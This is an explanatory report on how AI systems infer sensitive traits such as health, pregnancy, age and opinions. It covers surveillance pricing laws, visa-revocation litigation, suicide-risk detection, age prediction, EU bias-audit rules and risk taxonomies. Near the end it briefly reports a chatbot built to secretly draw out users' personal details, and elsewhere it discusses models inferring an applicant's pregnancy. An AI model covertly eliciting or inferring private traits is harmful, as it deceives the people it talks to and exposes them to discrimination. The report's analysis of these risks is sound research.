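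The authority sees a risk of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, and wants a human employee involved in every important decision. For example, an agency might find a debtor's beach photos, conclude that he is hiding money and pursue him harder, when his sister had paid for the holiday. But Nieuws.nl mentions no debtor harmed this way and does not specify whether the tools are language models.

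There is somewhat more evidence on prices. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) summarises a US Federal Trade Commission study of firms that help retailers adjust their prices. These firms may set individual prices using a shopper's demographics, browsing and past purchases. Retailers can track mouse movements and the products someone leaves in an online basket. Grocery stores were among the businesses using data from such firms. The summary documents the tools but doesn't identify a shopper who paid more because of an inferred trait.

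Maryland's governor signed a law in April 2026 that bans large food shops and grocery delivery services from using personal data to charge someone a higher price for most groceries. It also bans them from using data about protected characteristics to deny a customer an advantage that others get. The law took effect on 1 October, according to National Law Review's *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026). New Jersey banned similar pricing in July, including pricing based on data from cameras and sensors in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

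Maryland's law has many exemptions, including loyalty schemes, promotional offers and prices for customers who agree to share data. Suppose a shop infers that a customer has no car and can't easily go elsewhere. The law forbids the shop from charging her $6 for something that costs everyone else $5. But the shop could set the price at $6 and send temporary $1 discounts to everyone except her, which the exemption for promotions seems to allow. If the shop had inferred her religion instead, the rule on protected characteristics might prevent this.

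The state's attorney general must give a shop 45 days to fix a violation before taking action, and the law does not let customers sue. A shop that fails to fix the problem faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a repeat.

American courts have sometimes been unsympathetic to objections to commercial profiling. In 1995 an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim by American Express cardholders whose spending habits the company had used to profile them for marketing. The judges reasoned that the company had created the value of its lists by sorting and combining the names, so the cardholders had lost nothing. By that reasoning, people have a weaker claim to a share of their data's value when a company infers more from it.

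### When a government looks for opinions

The most serious documented case involves the US government's attempt to deport foreign students and academics over pro-Palestinian speech. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* recounts that in early 2025 the government reportedly began "Catch and Revoke", an "AI-fueled" review of student visa holders' social media accounts. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and their suit went to trial in Boston that July.

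Good Morning America reported that the trial revealed the government had looked into more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of activists. According to Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers*, the plaintiffs described a Homeland Security team that had reviewed thousands of posts. The government reportedly revoked more than 300 student visas in the first half of 2025, though not necessarily all because of online posts.

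In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had deliberately tried to chill free speech. According to the AAUP's summary, he wrote that they intended "to target a few for speaking out" and so frighten others. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court suspended that part of his order, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

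AI's contribution is much less clear. According to Global Freedom of Expression (2025), the plaintiffs argued that AI had flagged speech critical of Israel. But officials also built their reports on tips from Canary Mission and another private group, Betar US, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*. People can compile and check such a list without a language model. The case therefore documents a government punishing people for their opinions, but AI's role remains an allegation.

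Many of the protesters had also openly stated their opinions about the war in Gaza, so nobody had to infer them. Inference matters more when officials are looking for people with a particular attitude. Three large unions, led by the car workers' union UAW, are suing over what they describe as AI-assisted surveillance of foreigners' opinions. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) lists what the government is allegedly looking for, including "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or institutions, and comments that make light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

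A keyword search can't reliably detect a hostile attitude because that requires interpretation, which language models can do with little human effort. But the models could misread a post if, for example, a student quoted a slogan to criticise it or made a joke that an official would have understood. If the government revoked her visa over the post, she could lose her degree for an opinion she does not hold.

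Intelligence agencies may be doing much more of this in secret. Privacy International concludes that they appear to be using AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably assess people's sentiments, map their relationships and pick out targets. The group relied on leaked documents, official statements and vague procurement notices. These sources are decent evidence of what agencies want to do, but they don't show much about who has been hurt.

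### People who say less

Witnesses at the Boston trial testified that students and academics had censored themselves. In a complaint filed in May 2026, the unions similarly allege that members have deleted social media accounts, given up leadership roles and avoided union elections, and that some people decided not to join. American citizens have allegedly kept quiet too, for fear of drawing attention to foreign relatives and friends.

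In a separate case involving Stanford University's student newspaper, plaintiffs stopped publishing comments about Israel and Palestine online and also avoided clothes that might suggest a pro-Palestinian view, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

The unions' and students' accounts are still allegations, but the testimony in Boston is stronger evidence. The effect of AI is harder to separate from that of the arrests, which would have frightened people even if officials had read every post themselves. AI may add to the fear by making it plausible that the government reads everyone's posts. Even software that works badly can have this effect, because people react to what they think it can do.

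Courts have struggled with this kind of injury. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that people could not sue merely because they felt inhibited by government surveillance. According to Global Freedom of Expression, the court in the Boston case let the associations sue because their members' fear was objectively reasonable.

Companies can have a chilling effect too. In 2018 the press revealed that Grindr had shared users' HIV status with outside analytics firms. Some users said they would no longer give that information to any dating app, which could make it harder for potential partners to learn their status. Those users knew which field to leave blank, but someone who fears inference can't know which remarks are safe, so she may have to avoid even ordinary topics such as driving, bedtimes and concerts.

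### Persuasion and advertising

Manipulation means influencing people by exploiting a weakness or bias rather than by giving them reasons. Someone who resists a clumsy sales pitch may give in to one that arrives when she is lonely, and an advertiser could use inference to learn when she is lonely.

The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data about millions of Facebook users and tried to predict their personalities so it could target them with political messages. Citron and Solove cite it as an attempt to influence both the 2016 US presidential election and Britain's vote to leave the EU. The British part is doubtful, because the UK's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

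Cambridge Analytica closed in 2018, and in 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices. Data was misused, but nobody has established that the personality profiles changed anyone's vote. Manipulation is generally hard to prove because people rarely know what persuaded them. The case also predates chatbots like ChatGPT.

Chatbot conversations could give advertisers much richer material than Likes. In October 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise ads. It promised not to show ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. These topics closely match the GDPR's special categories of personal data.

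Meta's promise to exclude certain topics may not stop it from inferring information about them. If a woman asks the assistant for concerts without strobe lights, the topic is music, and the promise protects her only if Meta also excludes what her request implies about her health. The announcement establishes that Meta uses chats to target ads, but not that it infers illnesses from them or that an ad has manipulated anyone, so those harms are still predictions.

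### Why so few cases come to light

The people affected often have no way of finding out that they were. Citron and Solove give the example of an employer that pays an outside service to score job applicants. If the service marks a woman down because of data about her painful periods or infertility, she learns only that someone else got the job.

American law requires employers to show job applicants the background reports used against them, but courts have enforced such rights inconsistently. In 2018, one appeals court held that an employer had harmed an applicant by not giving her a copy of her report, because this kept her from responding to it. In another case that year, an employer had not told rejected applicants about their rights, but the court held that this had not injured them because they evidently knew enough to sue. By that logic, the failure injures only people who never learn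 about their rights, and they are unlikely to sue.

Early dismissals also keep evidence out of public view. Much of what people know about the deportation campaign emerged because that case reached trial. When judges dismiss a case after finding that storing data harms nobody, the company may never have to explain what it inferred. The shortage of documented victims is therefore weak evidence that few exist. Nobody has a good estimate, so it would be just as wrong to assume there must be thousands.

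Maryland's attorney general's office expected to need a lawyer and a technologist to enforce the state's grocery law, at about $325,000 a year. The legislature's analysts replied that it was unclear whether there would be enough complaints to justify extra staff. But a shopper usually sees only her own price, so she may never learn that she has something to complain about.

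## When can inferring a sensitive trait be justified?

Some companies infer sensitive traits to protect people. They look for signs that a chatbot user is suicidal, guess whether a user is under 18, or estimate people's ethnic origin to check whether a system discriminates against them. These uses are easiest to defend when a wrong guess does the person little harm, and harder to defend when the guess leads the company to alert someone else or make the person prove who they are.

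Four questions help to compare them:

1. Does the inference serve its protective aim?
2. Would something less intrusive work as well?
3. Who sees the result?
4. Can the person contest it?

### Looking for signs of suicide risk

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her death is a strong argument for detecting suicidal thoughts in text, because nobody who could have helped her knew what was in those chats.

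Rottenberg stated her thoughts, so software would not have had to infer them. Detection becomes attribute inference when the signs are indirect. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for AI companies and clinicians, gives examples such as people writing that they are a burden or feel cut off from others. The best predictor is past self-harm, but most AI systems cannot access that history.

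OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a base rate this low, false alarms can easily outnumber real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false alarms, but does not say how many.

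Suppose a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million weekly users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and 9,985 others, so only about 12% of the flags would be right. Even among people whom clinicians correctly place at high risk, only three or four in every hundred would die by suicide over the next couple of years, according to a founder of the first suicide prevention centre quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz.

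OpenAI has published more about how ChatGPT responds to distress than about how accurately ChatGPT detects it. An October 2025 update raised the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards from 77% to 91% on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. In May 2026 the company announced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying remarks in earlier chats, which ChatGPT can use if a later chat raises a serious concern. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm were spread over several chats.

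The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. A mistaken note could make a harmless question look like a warning sign. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, but its announcement doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct them.

### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is to show the user a helpline. In December 2025, Anthropic described a small AI model that scans conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and displays a banner with sources of help when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. The model also flags fiction about suicide, but this does almost no harm because a novelist can ignore the banner.

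A person in danger can ignore a crisis number shown by a chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot may not be giving adequate support if it ends the conversation and displays the number. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety, in which a personal introduction to a mental health service worked significantly better than an electronic referral.

OpenAI went further in May 2026 by letting adults nominate a friend or relative whom it may alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

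1. The user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If the monitoring software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details or transcripts of the chat.

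Arthur Evans heads the American Psychological Association, which worked with OpenAI on the feature. He praised this kind of help for preserving people's choice. It is better than Samaritans Radar, which scanned people's tweets without asking them. But someone who is hiding her thoughts from everyone she knows may never nominate a contact.

The sample alert on OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns the recipient that the system can misinterpret conversations. A user can remove her contact at any time, but the page describes no way to dispute an alert, whereas OpenAI lets people appeal bans for breaking its rules. A user whose contact receives a mistaken alert at least knows about it and can explain, though the contact may not believe her.

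Calling the police would be much more intrusive. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did this for self-harm, and OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not, out of respect for users' privacy. Emergency intervention can be dangerous, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric ward. If they expected a chatbot to report them, they might stop confiding in it, and the detector could no longer identify that they were at risk.

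Teenagers have less choice, because OpenAI can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. In October 2026, a test by the child-safety group Common Sense Media set off only two parental alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. How bad that result is depends on how many of the prompts described an emergency. Lowering the threshold for alerts would catch more emergencies, but also tell more parents about ordinary unhappiness that their children wanted to keep private.

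### Guessing a user's age

Age is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, though China's law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. Companies estimate age because children can enter a false date of birth. OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from their behavior and account information. If the model estimates that they are, the account gets extra protections, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth.

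The aim is reasonable, but the system seems to have no published error rate, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. GPT-4's results on Reddit profiles offer little reassurance, because guesses within five years counted as correct in that test, so 20 would be a correct answer for a 15-year-old.

Suppose 10% of a million users are under 18, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults. It would protect 90,000 minors and miss 10,000, but it would also put 45,000 adults in teen mode, where they would make up a third of the users. A company could put fewer adults in teen mode by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more children. OpenAI makes the opposite choice and treats users as teenagers when their age is unclear, according to Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user*.

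Asking everyone for identity documents would probably be more accurate than guessing ages, but it would take sensitive records from millions of adults who have given no reason to doubt their age. Guessing first and checking only the doubtful cases is less intrusive. The least intrusive option would be to give everyone the protections that teenagers get, so that nobody's age mattered, but adults would lose access to material that is legal and suitable for them.

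Adults can contest OpenAI's guess about their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that users whose accounts move into teen mode receive an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. They keep their accounts in the meantime, and OpenAI stops predicting their age once they have verified it.

However, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* points out that an adult whose age the model misjudges may have to verify it with an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI's error can therefore lead that person to give more personal data to a second company. OpenAI called its age checks a "privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

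*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that child-safety experts said OpenAI should have to prove itself before it is trusted this way. The appeal process also does not help a 15-year-old whom the model mistakes for an adult, since he may not want the mistake corrected.

An age guess can also change how a system responds to its other guesses. Dexerto reports that OpenAI said it would try to reach the parents of a minor who shows signs of distress, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. An adult in teen mode might therefore face a police visit that OpenAI's policy for adults was meant to prevent. The guesses about age and distress may each be fairly reliable, but she would suffer if both were wrong.

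### Checking whether a system discriminates

An auditor checking whether a bank's lending software treats ethnic groups equally has to compare approval rates between the groups, and therefore has to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity.

The simplest way is to ask applicants on a separate form that the lending staff never see. If too few people answer, the auditor could estimate ethnic origin from names and postcodes, but errors in the labels would distort the comparison. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the software approves 70% of one and 50% of the other. If the labels are right 80% of the time in both groups, and the errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the auditor will find:

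- 66% approval for people labelled as members of the first group (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50)
- 54% approval for people labelled as members of the second group (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70).

A real gap of 20 points has shrunk to 12. In this simple case, the formula is:

measured gap = (2 × accuracy − 1) × true gap

If the labels were no better than a coin toss, the gap would vanish and a discriminatory system would look fair. An auditor who knows how accurate the labels are can correct for this by dividing the measured gap of 12 by 0.6 to get the true gap of 20. The auditor can therefore measure the gap between groups correctly even though one person in five is mislabelled. The correction fails if the errors are related to the decisions, for example if the method mostly recognises members of a minority who live in poor districts, where the bank rejects more people anyway.

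Some audits can avoid using real people's data. A tester could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This would show whether the name affects the software's output, but it could miss a seemingly neutral rule, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, that might mostly affect people who have been ill.

### The exception in the EU AI Act

The GDPR's general ban on processing sensitive data makes such audits legally difficult. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, therefore made an exception. It let companies that develop AI systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire.

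The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a broader exception, Article 4a, which came into force on 27 July 2026. It also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and extends to systems and models that are not high-risk. The lawmakers reasoned that bias can arise in such systems too, giving the example of software that scores applications for public permits, which can effectively shut some groups out of public services.

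An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the sensitive data and keep it secure, including by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
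- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The European Commission had proposed a looser standard than strict necessity for the extension. The EU's data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but asked for strict necessity, according to the law firm Matheson. The European Parliament also backed strict necessity, and the final law includes it. Outside high-risk systems, the exception is still broad, though it covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

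EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, argues that the change could turn the use of highly sensitive data in AI development from an exception into the norm. Most of the AI Act's other requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so regulators will find it harder to notice misuse. The groups also doubt that replacing names with codes protects people, since AI tools can increasingly re-identify them. The tests on Hacker News accounts suggest this worry is justified.

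The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) stresses the harm that biased AI can do to disabled people. The critics at EDRi would probably not dispute this. The disagreement is over whether the safeguards are strong enough. One weakness of Article 4a is that it permits organisations outside the high-risk category to look for bias but does not require them to. The main obligations for many high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, so companies can already use sensitive data for a bias audit but often don't have to carry one out.

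The ban on sharing the data limits who can see it, but may keep an independent auditor from checking the company's work. Article 4a does not give people a special right to see or dispute their labels, though it leaves their GDPR rights in place. It also does not mention estimating traits. An organisation that guesses applicants' religion from their names creates a sensitive record about people who may have deliberately left that question blank.

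### What a wrong guess costs

Good intentions can't distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones, because almost anyone can claim them. An employer could say that it scans staff messages for signs of depression to offer help. It might use the same software as a chatbot company, but the results would go to someone who decides on promotions, so employees would have good reason to fear correct guesses as well as wrong ones.

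The helpline banner is easy to defend because the result goes only to the person it concerns. A discrimination audit can be defensible because it tests the system. Nobody has to act on any individual's label, so a mislabelled person should not be treated differently. That defence no longer holds if the bank keeps the labels and its marketing department uses them.

Alerts and age checks do affect individuals, so they need more justification. Trusted Contact is partly justified because the user agreed in advance, chose the recipient and hears about the concern first. The justification for age prediction relies more on the appeal process. It would be stronger if OpenAI published how many adults and children the system misclassifies and found a way to correct mistakes without asking users to show their face or an ID.

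The firm with the epilepsy list could also claim to protect people, for example by warning those on the list not to drive. But most of the warnings would go to people without epilepsy, and the firm would still have the names of everyone on the list. It could instead warn all drivers about the risks of driving with epilepsy, without inferring anything about anyone.

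## Where does the best-known taxonomy of language-model risks place these harms?

The taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues puts attribute inference under "information hazards", along with leaks of memorised data. It puts surveillance under malicious use, and it puts chatbots that get people to reveal secrets under harms from human-computer interaction. The same inference can fall into several of these categories, and a wrong inference doesn't fit well in any of them.

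Suppose a manager is choosing between two job applicants. In her emails, one applicant has asked for an afternoon interview because mornings are difficult at the moment, and has asked whether she could avoid flying in the spring. The manager pastes the emails into a language model and asks whether they suggest that she is pregnant. The answer is that they probably do, and he hires the other applicant.

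### Twenty-one risks in six areas

The team began its report in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter, revised version of that report, written for a conference in June 2022.

DeepMind researchers from several disciplines held workshops where they tried to foresee the risks. They then looked for gaps by reading widely, from political science and gender studies to technical tests and news articles. This was a sensible way to get a broad list quickly, but the participants worked for a company that builds such models. The team acknowledged that it would need other perspectives later.

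The 2021 report groups its 21 risks by mechanism, meaning the way the harm comes about:

| Area | How the harm arises | Risks | Already observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reflects unjust or abusive language in its training data | 4 | 4 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous information that is true | 3 | 1 |
| Misinformation harms | The model produces false or poor information | 3 | 3 |
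| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm on purpose | 4 | 0 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the model and may trust it too much | 3 | 1 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | 4 | 2 |

A risk counted as "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models. The other ten were "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet seen them there but the team thought them likely enough to deserve attention.

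The 2022 version renames two areas and merges or splits some entries. It still gives the total as 21 risks, although its headings add up to 20. It also relabels some risks, not always because of new evidence. Disinformation changed from "anticipated" to "observed", partly because of a student's computer-written blog post that the 2021 report had already described. Unequal access to the benefits of language models changed from "observed" to "anticipated".

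The taxonomy became a standard reference. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, took the 2022 version as its starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited works in the review. *Safety Nudges* (2026) still compares its list of chatbot risks with the taxonomy.

### Where sensitive data comes in

Four entries in the 2022 version deal directly with sensitive data. Small changes to the applicant's story move it from one to another:

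| Entry | Area | Label in 2022 | Version of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking sensitive information | Information hazards | Observed | The model repeats a forum post about her pregnancy from its training data |
| Correctly inferring sensitive information | Information hazards | Anticipated | The model works out from her emails that she is pregnant |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Malicious uses | Anticipated | The firm scans all its employees' messages for signs of pregnancy |
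| Exploiting users' trust to obtain private information | Human-computer interaction harms | Anticipated | A friendly recruitment chatbot gets her to mention her due date |

The evidence was strongest for leaks. Researchers had found phone numbers and email addresses in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, without trying to trick it into revealing them. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, and its maker was fined for collecting users' data without consent.

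The team warned, like Mühlhoff, that inferences from other people's data can be enough to violate someone's privacy. They also noted that critics trace research on such inferences back to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and that inferences about some traits may never be accurate.

However, both versions describe a model inferring traits of "the person providing the input prompt". In the example, that person is the manager, so the wording doesn't cover the applicant, who never used the model. The team probably meant to include people like her, because the 2021 report illustrates the risk with a user who asks about a politician's private life. Mireshghallah and Li are clearer, classifying the victim of attribute inference as a bystander and the person who sees the result as a malicious user.

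The surveillance entry is mainly about scale. Sifting through a population's messages used to take millions of analysts, but a model can learn to recognise a type of text from a few examples. The 2021 report gives the example of someone asking a model to flag any text that criticises the government. The same ability already had an accepted use in content moderation, where software was finding up to 95% of the hate speech that social networks removed.

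In the entry on trust, the user reveals the information herself, so the model may not have to infer anything. In the report's invented example, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on her mood and asks how she feels. In one experiment, people disclosed more to a chatbot that seemed human than to one that seemed like a machine. Knowing that a chatbot isn't human may also encourage disclosure, because people worry less about being judged.

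### Different causes, different remedies

A leak and an inference can feel the same to the person concerned, but the 2021 report argues that they "differ entirely in their root cause". If the model memorised the applicant's forum post, the developer could have removed the post before training or used differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

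P(answer, if her data is included) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(answer, if her data is left out)

The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including her post can make any particular answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The model therefore can't reveal much that it could have learned only from her.

Differential privacy during training does almost nothing to prevent the manager's inference. So many people have written about feeling sick in early pregnancy that the model would learn the connection without her post. The manager includes the emails in the question, which this protection does not cover.

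To reduce harms from inference, the 2021 report suggests "preventing the model from making certain types of inferences". But a model that never inferred pregnancy would be useless to a woman asking whether her symptoms meant she was pregnant. A recruitment tool could refuse such questions while a medical tool answered them, and the report does say that these harms may be tied to specific applications. However, both versions of the taxonomy largely exclude risks that depend on the application, so they contain little about restricting inferences in particular applications, where this remedy would probably work best.

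The 2022 version offers even less, because it discusses remedies in detail only for observed risks and so gives none in its paragraph on inference. Its summary table lists two technical remedies for information hazards as a whole: differential privacy and responsible release, which includes deciding who gets access to a model. Restricting access would stop the manager only if it kept out ordinary customers.

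The two causes can also combine. The model might have memorized a public post about the applicant's fertility treatment and use it to interpret her emails. Deleting the post would then make the guess less certain but might not prevent it. The 2022 version also mixes the two causes, because it includes under leaking a prediction that models may one day infer military secrets by combining data. The distinction is still useful, because a developer who doesn't know where an answer came from may spend years cleaning training data without stopping the model from answering the manager's question.

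### When she is not pregnant

The category of information hazards comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious.

The category suits privacy in some respects. It doesn't require bad intentions, as Bostrom shows with a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more. He also describes "attention hazards", where drawing attention to already known information increases the risk. This fits the case of the manager, who already had the emails but might not have noticed what they implied.

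The restriction to true information is a poor fit for inference because models often guess wrong. The 2021 report already recognised that institutions such as employers could harm people whom a model misclassifies. Under a heading that still says "correctly inferring", the 2022 version states more generally that an inference can be "false, but believed to be correct" and can lead to discrimination once someone shares it or acts on it.

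The word excludes many people. Suppose the manager's firm asks its question about 1,000 women, 40 of whom are pregnant. If the model flags 90% of the pregnant women and 10% of the others, it flags 36 women who are pregnant and 96 who are not. The firm rejects all 132 for the same reason, but the heading covers only the 36 who are pregnant.

The other 96 don't fit well under misinformation, even though the model gave the firm false information about them. That area mostly covers people who are harmed by believing something false themselves, such as a patient who takes the wrong dose. Here the firm believes the falsehood and the woman loses the job. Filing the 96 there would also separate them from women whom the firm treated the same way. Dropping "correctly" from the heading would be simpler, though the entry would then no longer be purely an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

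### One manager in three categories

Suppose that the applicant really is pregnant. The case then belongs under information hazards, because the model correctly inferred something private about her.

The manager's use of the model also counts as malicious if he meant to reject her for being pregnant, because the malicious-use area covers people who intentionally use a model to cause harm. However, none of its four entries mentions hiring, and the closest one, surveillance, is about watching large numbers of people. If he had asked only to offer her a more comfortable chair, his use would not be malicious, though she might still object to the question.

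Finally, the case is discrimination, because she lost an opportunity for an unfair reason. The 2021 report calls this an allocational harm and gives the example of Amazon's experimental recruitment tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The tool had learned from the company's past hiring, which favoured men, and Amazon later abandoned it. The manager's model may have no such bias. It could answer his question accurately, and he could then use the answer to discriminate. But if the model guessed that she was pregnant mainly because she is 31 and recently married, it would also be repeating a stereotype.

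Each category directs attention to a different part of the story and suggests a different response:

| Category | What it focuses on | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | The model's answer | Stop recruitment tools from inferring pregnancy |
| Malicious uses | The manager's purpose | Monitor how customers use the model and suspend those who abuse it |
| Discrimination | The job she lost | Check the firm's hiring decisions for bias against women |

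### Is the overlap a fault?

The taxonomy places the same harm under three headings because the headings are based on different criteria. "Information hazards" describes what the model produces, "malicious uses" describes what the user intends, and "discrimination" describes what happens to the victim.

The categories overlap mostly because the taxonomy sorts harms by mechanism, and a harm usually has several causes. The applicant would have kept her chance of the job if the model had refused to answer, if the manager had not asked, or if he had ignored the answer. One of the main aims of Weidinger and colleagues was to find ways to prevent harm, and putting the case in a single category would hide two of these three causes from a team trying to do that.

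The overlap causes trouble when people use the taxonomy to count incidents or assign responsibility. Someone counting incidents might count this one three times, or file it only under discrimination and report that no privacy incidents occurred. The developer can call the case malicious use and blame the manager, while the manager blames the model for offering an opinion about her body.

The categories are also too general to show how serious a particular use is. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls such taxonomies invaluable for mapping possible harms but "too broad for individual risk assessments". The inference that lost the applicant her job could be useful in an antenatal clinic, but both uses would fall into the same category in the taxonomy.

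### From "anticipated" to "observed"

By 2022, researchers had used software other than large language models to predict people's politics, age and addiction relapses from their tweets. Weidinger and colleagues did not cite a test in which a large language model did the same, but they expected more of the anticipated risks to be observed over time.

The taxonomy's label for inference was out of date by October 2023, when Staab and colleagues published what they call the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained language models infer personal attributes from text. Later tests on real people's writing added to the evidence, as did the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues produced in 2026.

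Whether this is enough depends on what "observed" means. The 2022 version requires evidence in language models, and the experiments clearly provide it. The 2021 report suggests a stricter test, because it applies "anticipated" to risks that still need further work to show "real-world manifestations". The evidence for those is thinner, since no documented case shows that a language model's inference harmed a particular person. Companies appear to be starting to build personal profiles, though. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse Is Building Dossiers on Your Friends and Family* (2026), Meta's assistant Muse compiles detailed profiles of users' friends and relatives, including people who never signed up. These profiles could contain both what users said about their friends and what the assistant inferred.

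The looser test seems fairer because the 2022 version applied it to leaks. That version cited as evidence that GPT-2 had produced people's contact details and that a coding assistant had revealed working access keys, but it did not identify anyone who had suffered as a result. By the same standard, inference is now an observed risk.

The other two anticipated entries are harder to judge. Companies already use what people tell chatbots to target advertising, but the chatbot designed to secretly draw out personal details was tested on a simulated user. AI may have helped the US government find foreign students who criticised Israel, but its role is still only alleged.

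*The AI risk repository*, published in August 2024, reproduced the labels from the 2022 paper, so it still listed inferring sensitive information as "Anticipated" ten months after the Reddit study.

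## How do later taxonomies classify these harms, and what follows from the choice?

If a manager asks a model whether an applicant is pregnant, most later taxonomies would classify the harm as a privacy problem, but they differ on what kind. Few have a clear category for the harm to an applicant whom the model wrongly labels as pregnant. The choice of category has practical effects because researchers build tests from these taxonomies and companies write rules that resemble them. A typical privacy test checks whether a model will reveal a private phone number, and a model that passes can still answer the manager's question.

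### One database, two ways of sorting

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* is a database of more than 1,700 risks drawn from 74 existing frameworks. It began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The database classifies the risks in two ways.

The causal taxonomy covers how, when and why a risk arises:

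- Entity: an AI system, a human or something else causes it.
- Intent: the outcome is intentional, unintentional or unclear.
- Timing: the risk arises before deployment, after it or at no stated time.

A coder who looks at the manager's question would classify the harm as caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment. If the coder looks at the model's answer instead, the cause is an AI system and the harm is arguably unintentional, since nobody built the model to screen out pregnant women. Both codings are defensible, but they agree only on the timing. A developer can at least learn from the timing that the harm comes from how people use the finished model.

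The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Inference belongs to subdomain 2.1, which covers "obtaining, leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". This subdomain is in the privacy and security domain, which also includes attacks on AI systems. A security team in charge of the whole domain would know how to keep intruders out, but that wouldn't stop the manager, who is an ordinary customer using the model as it was sold to him.

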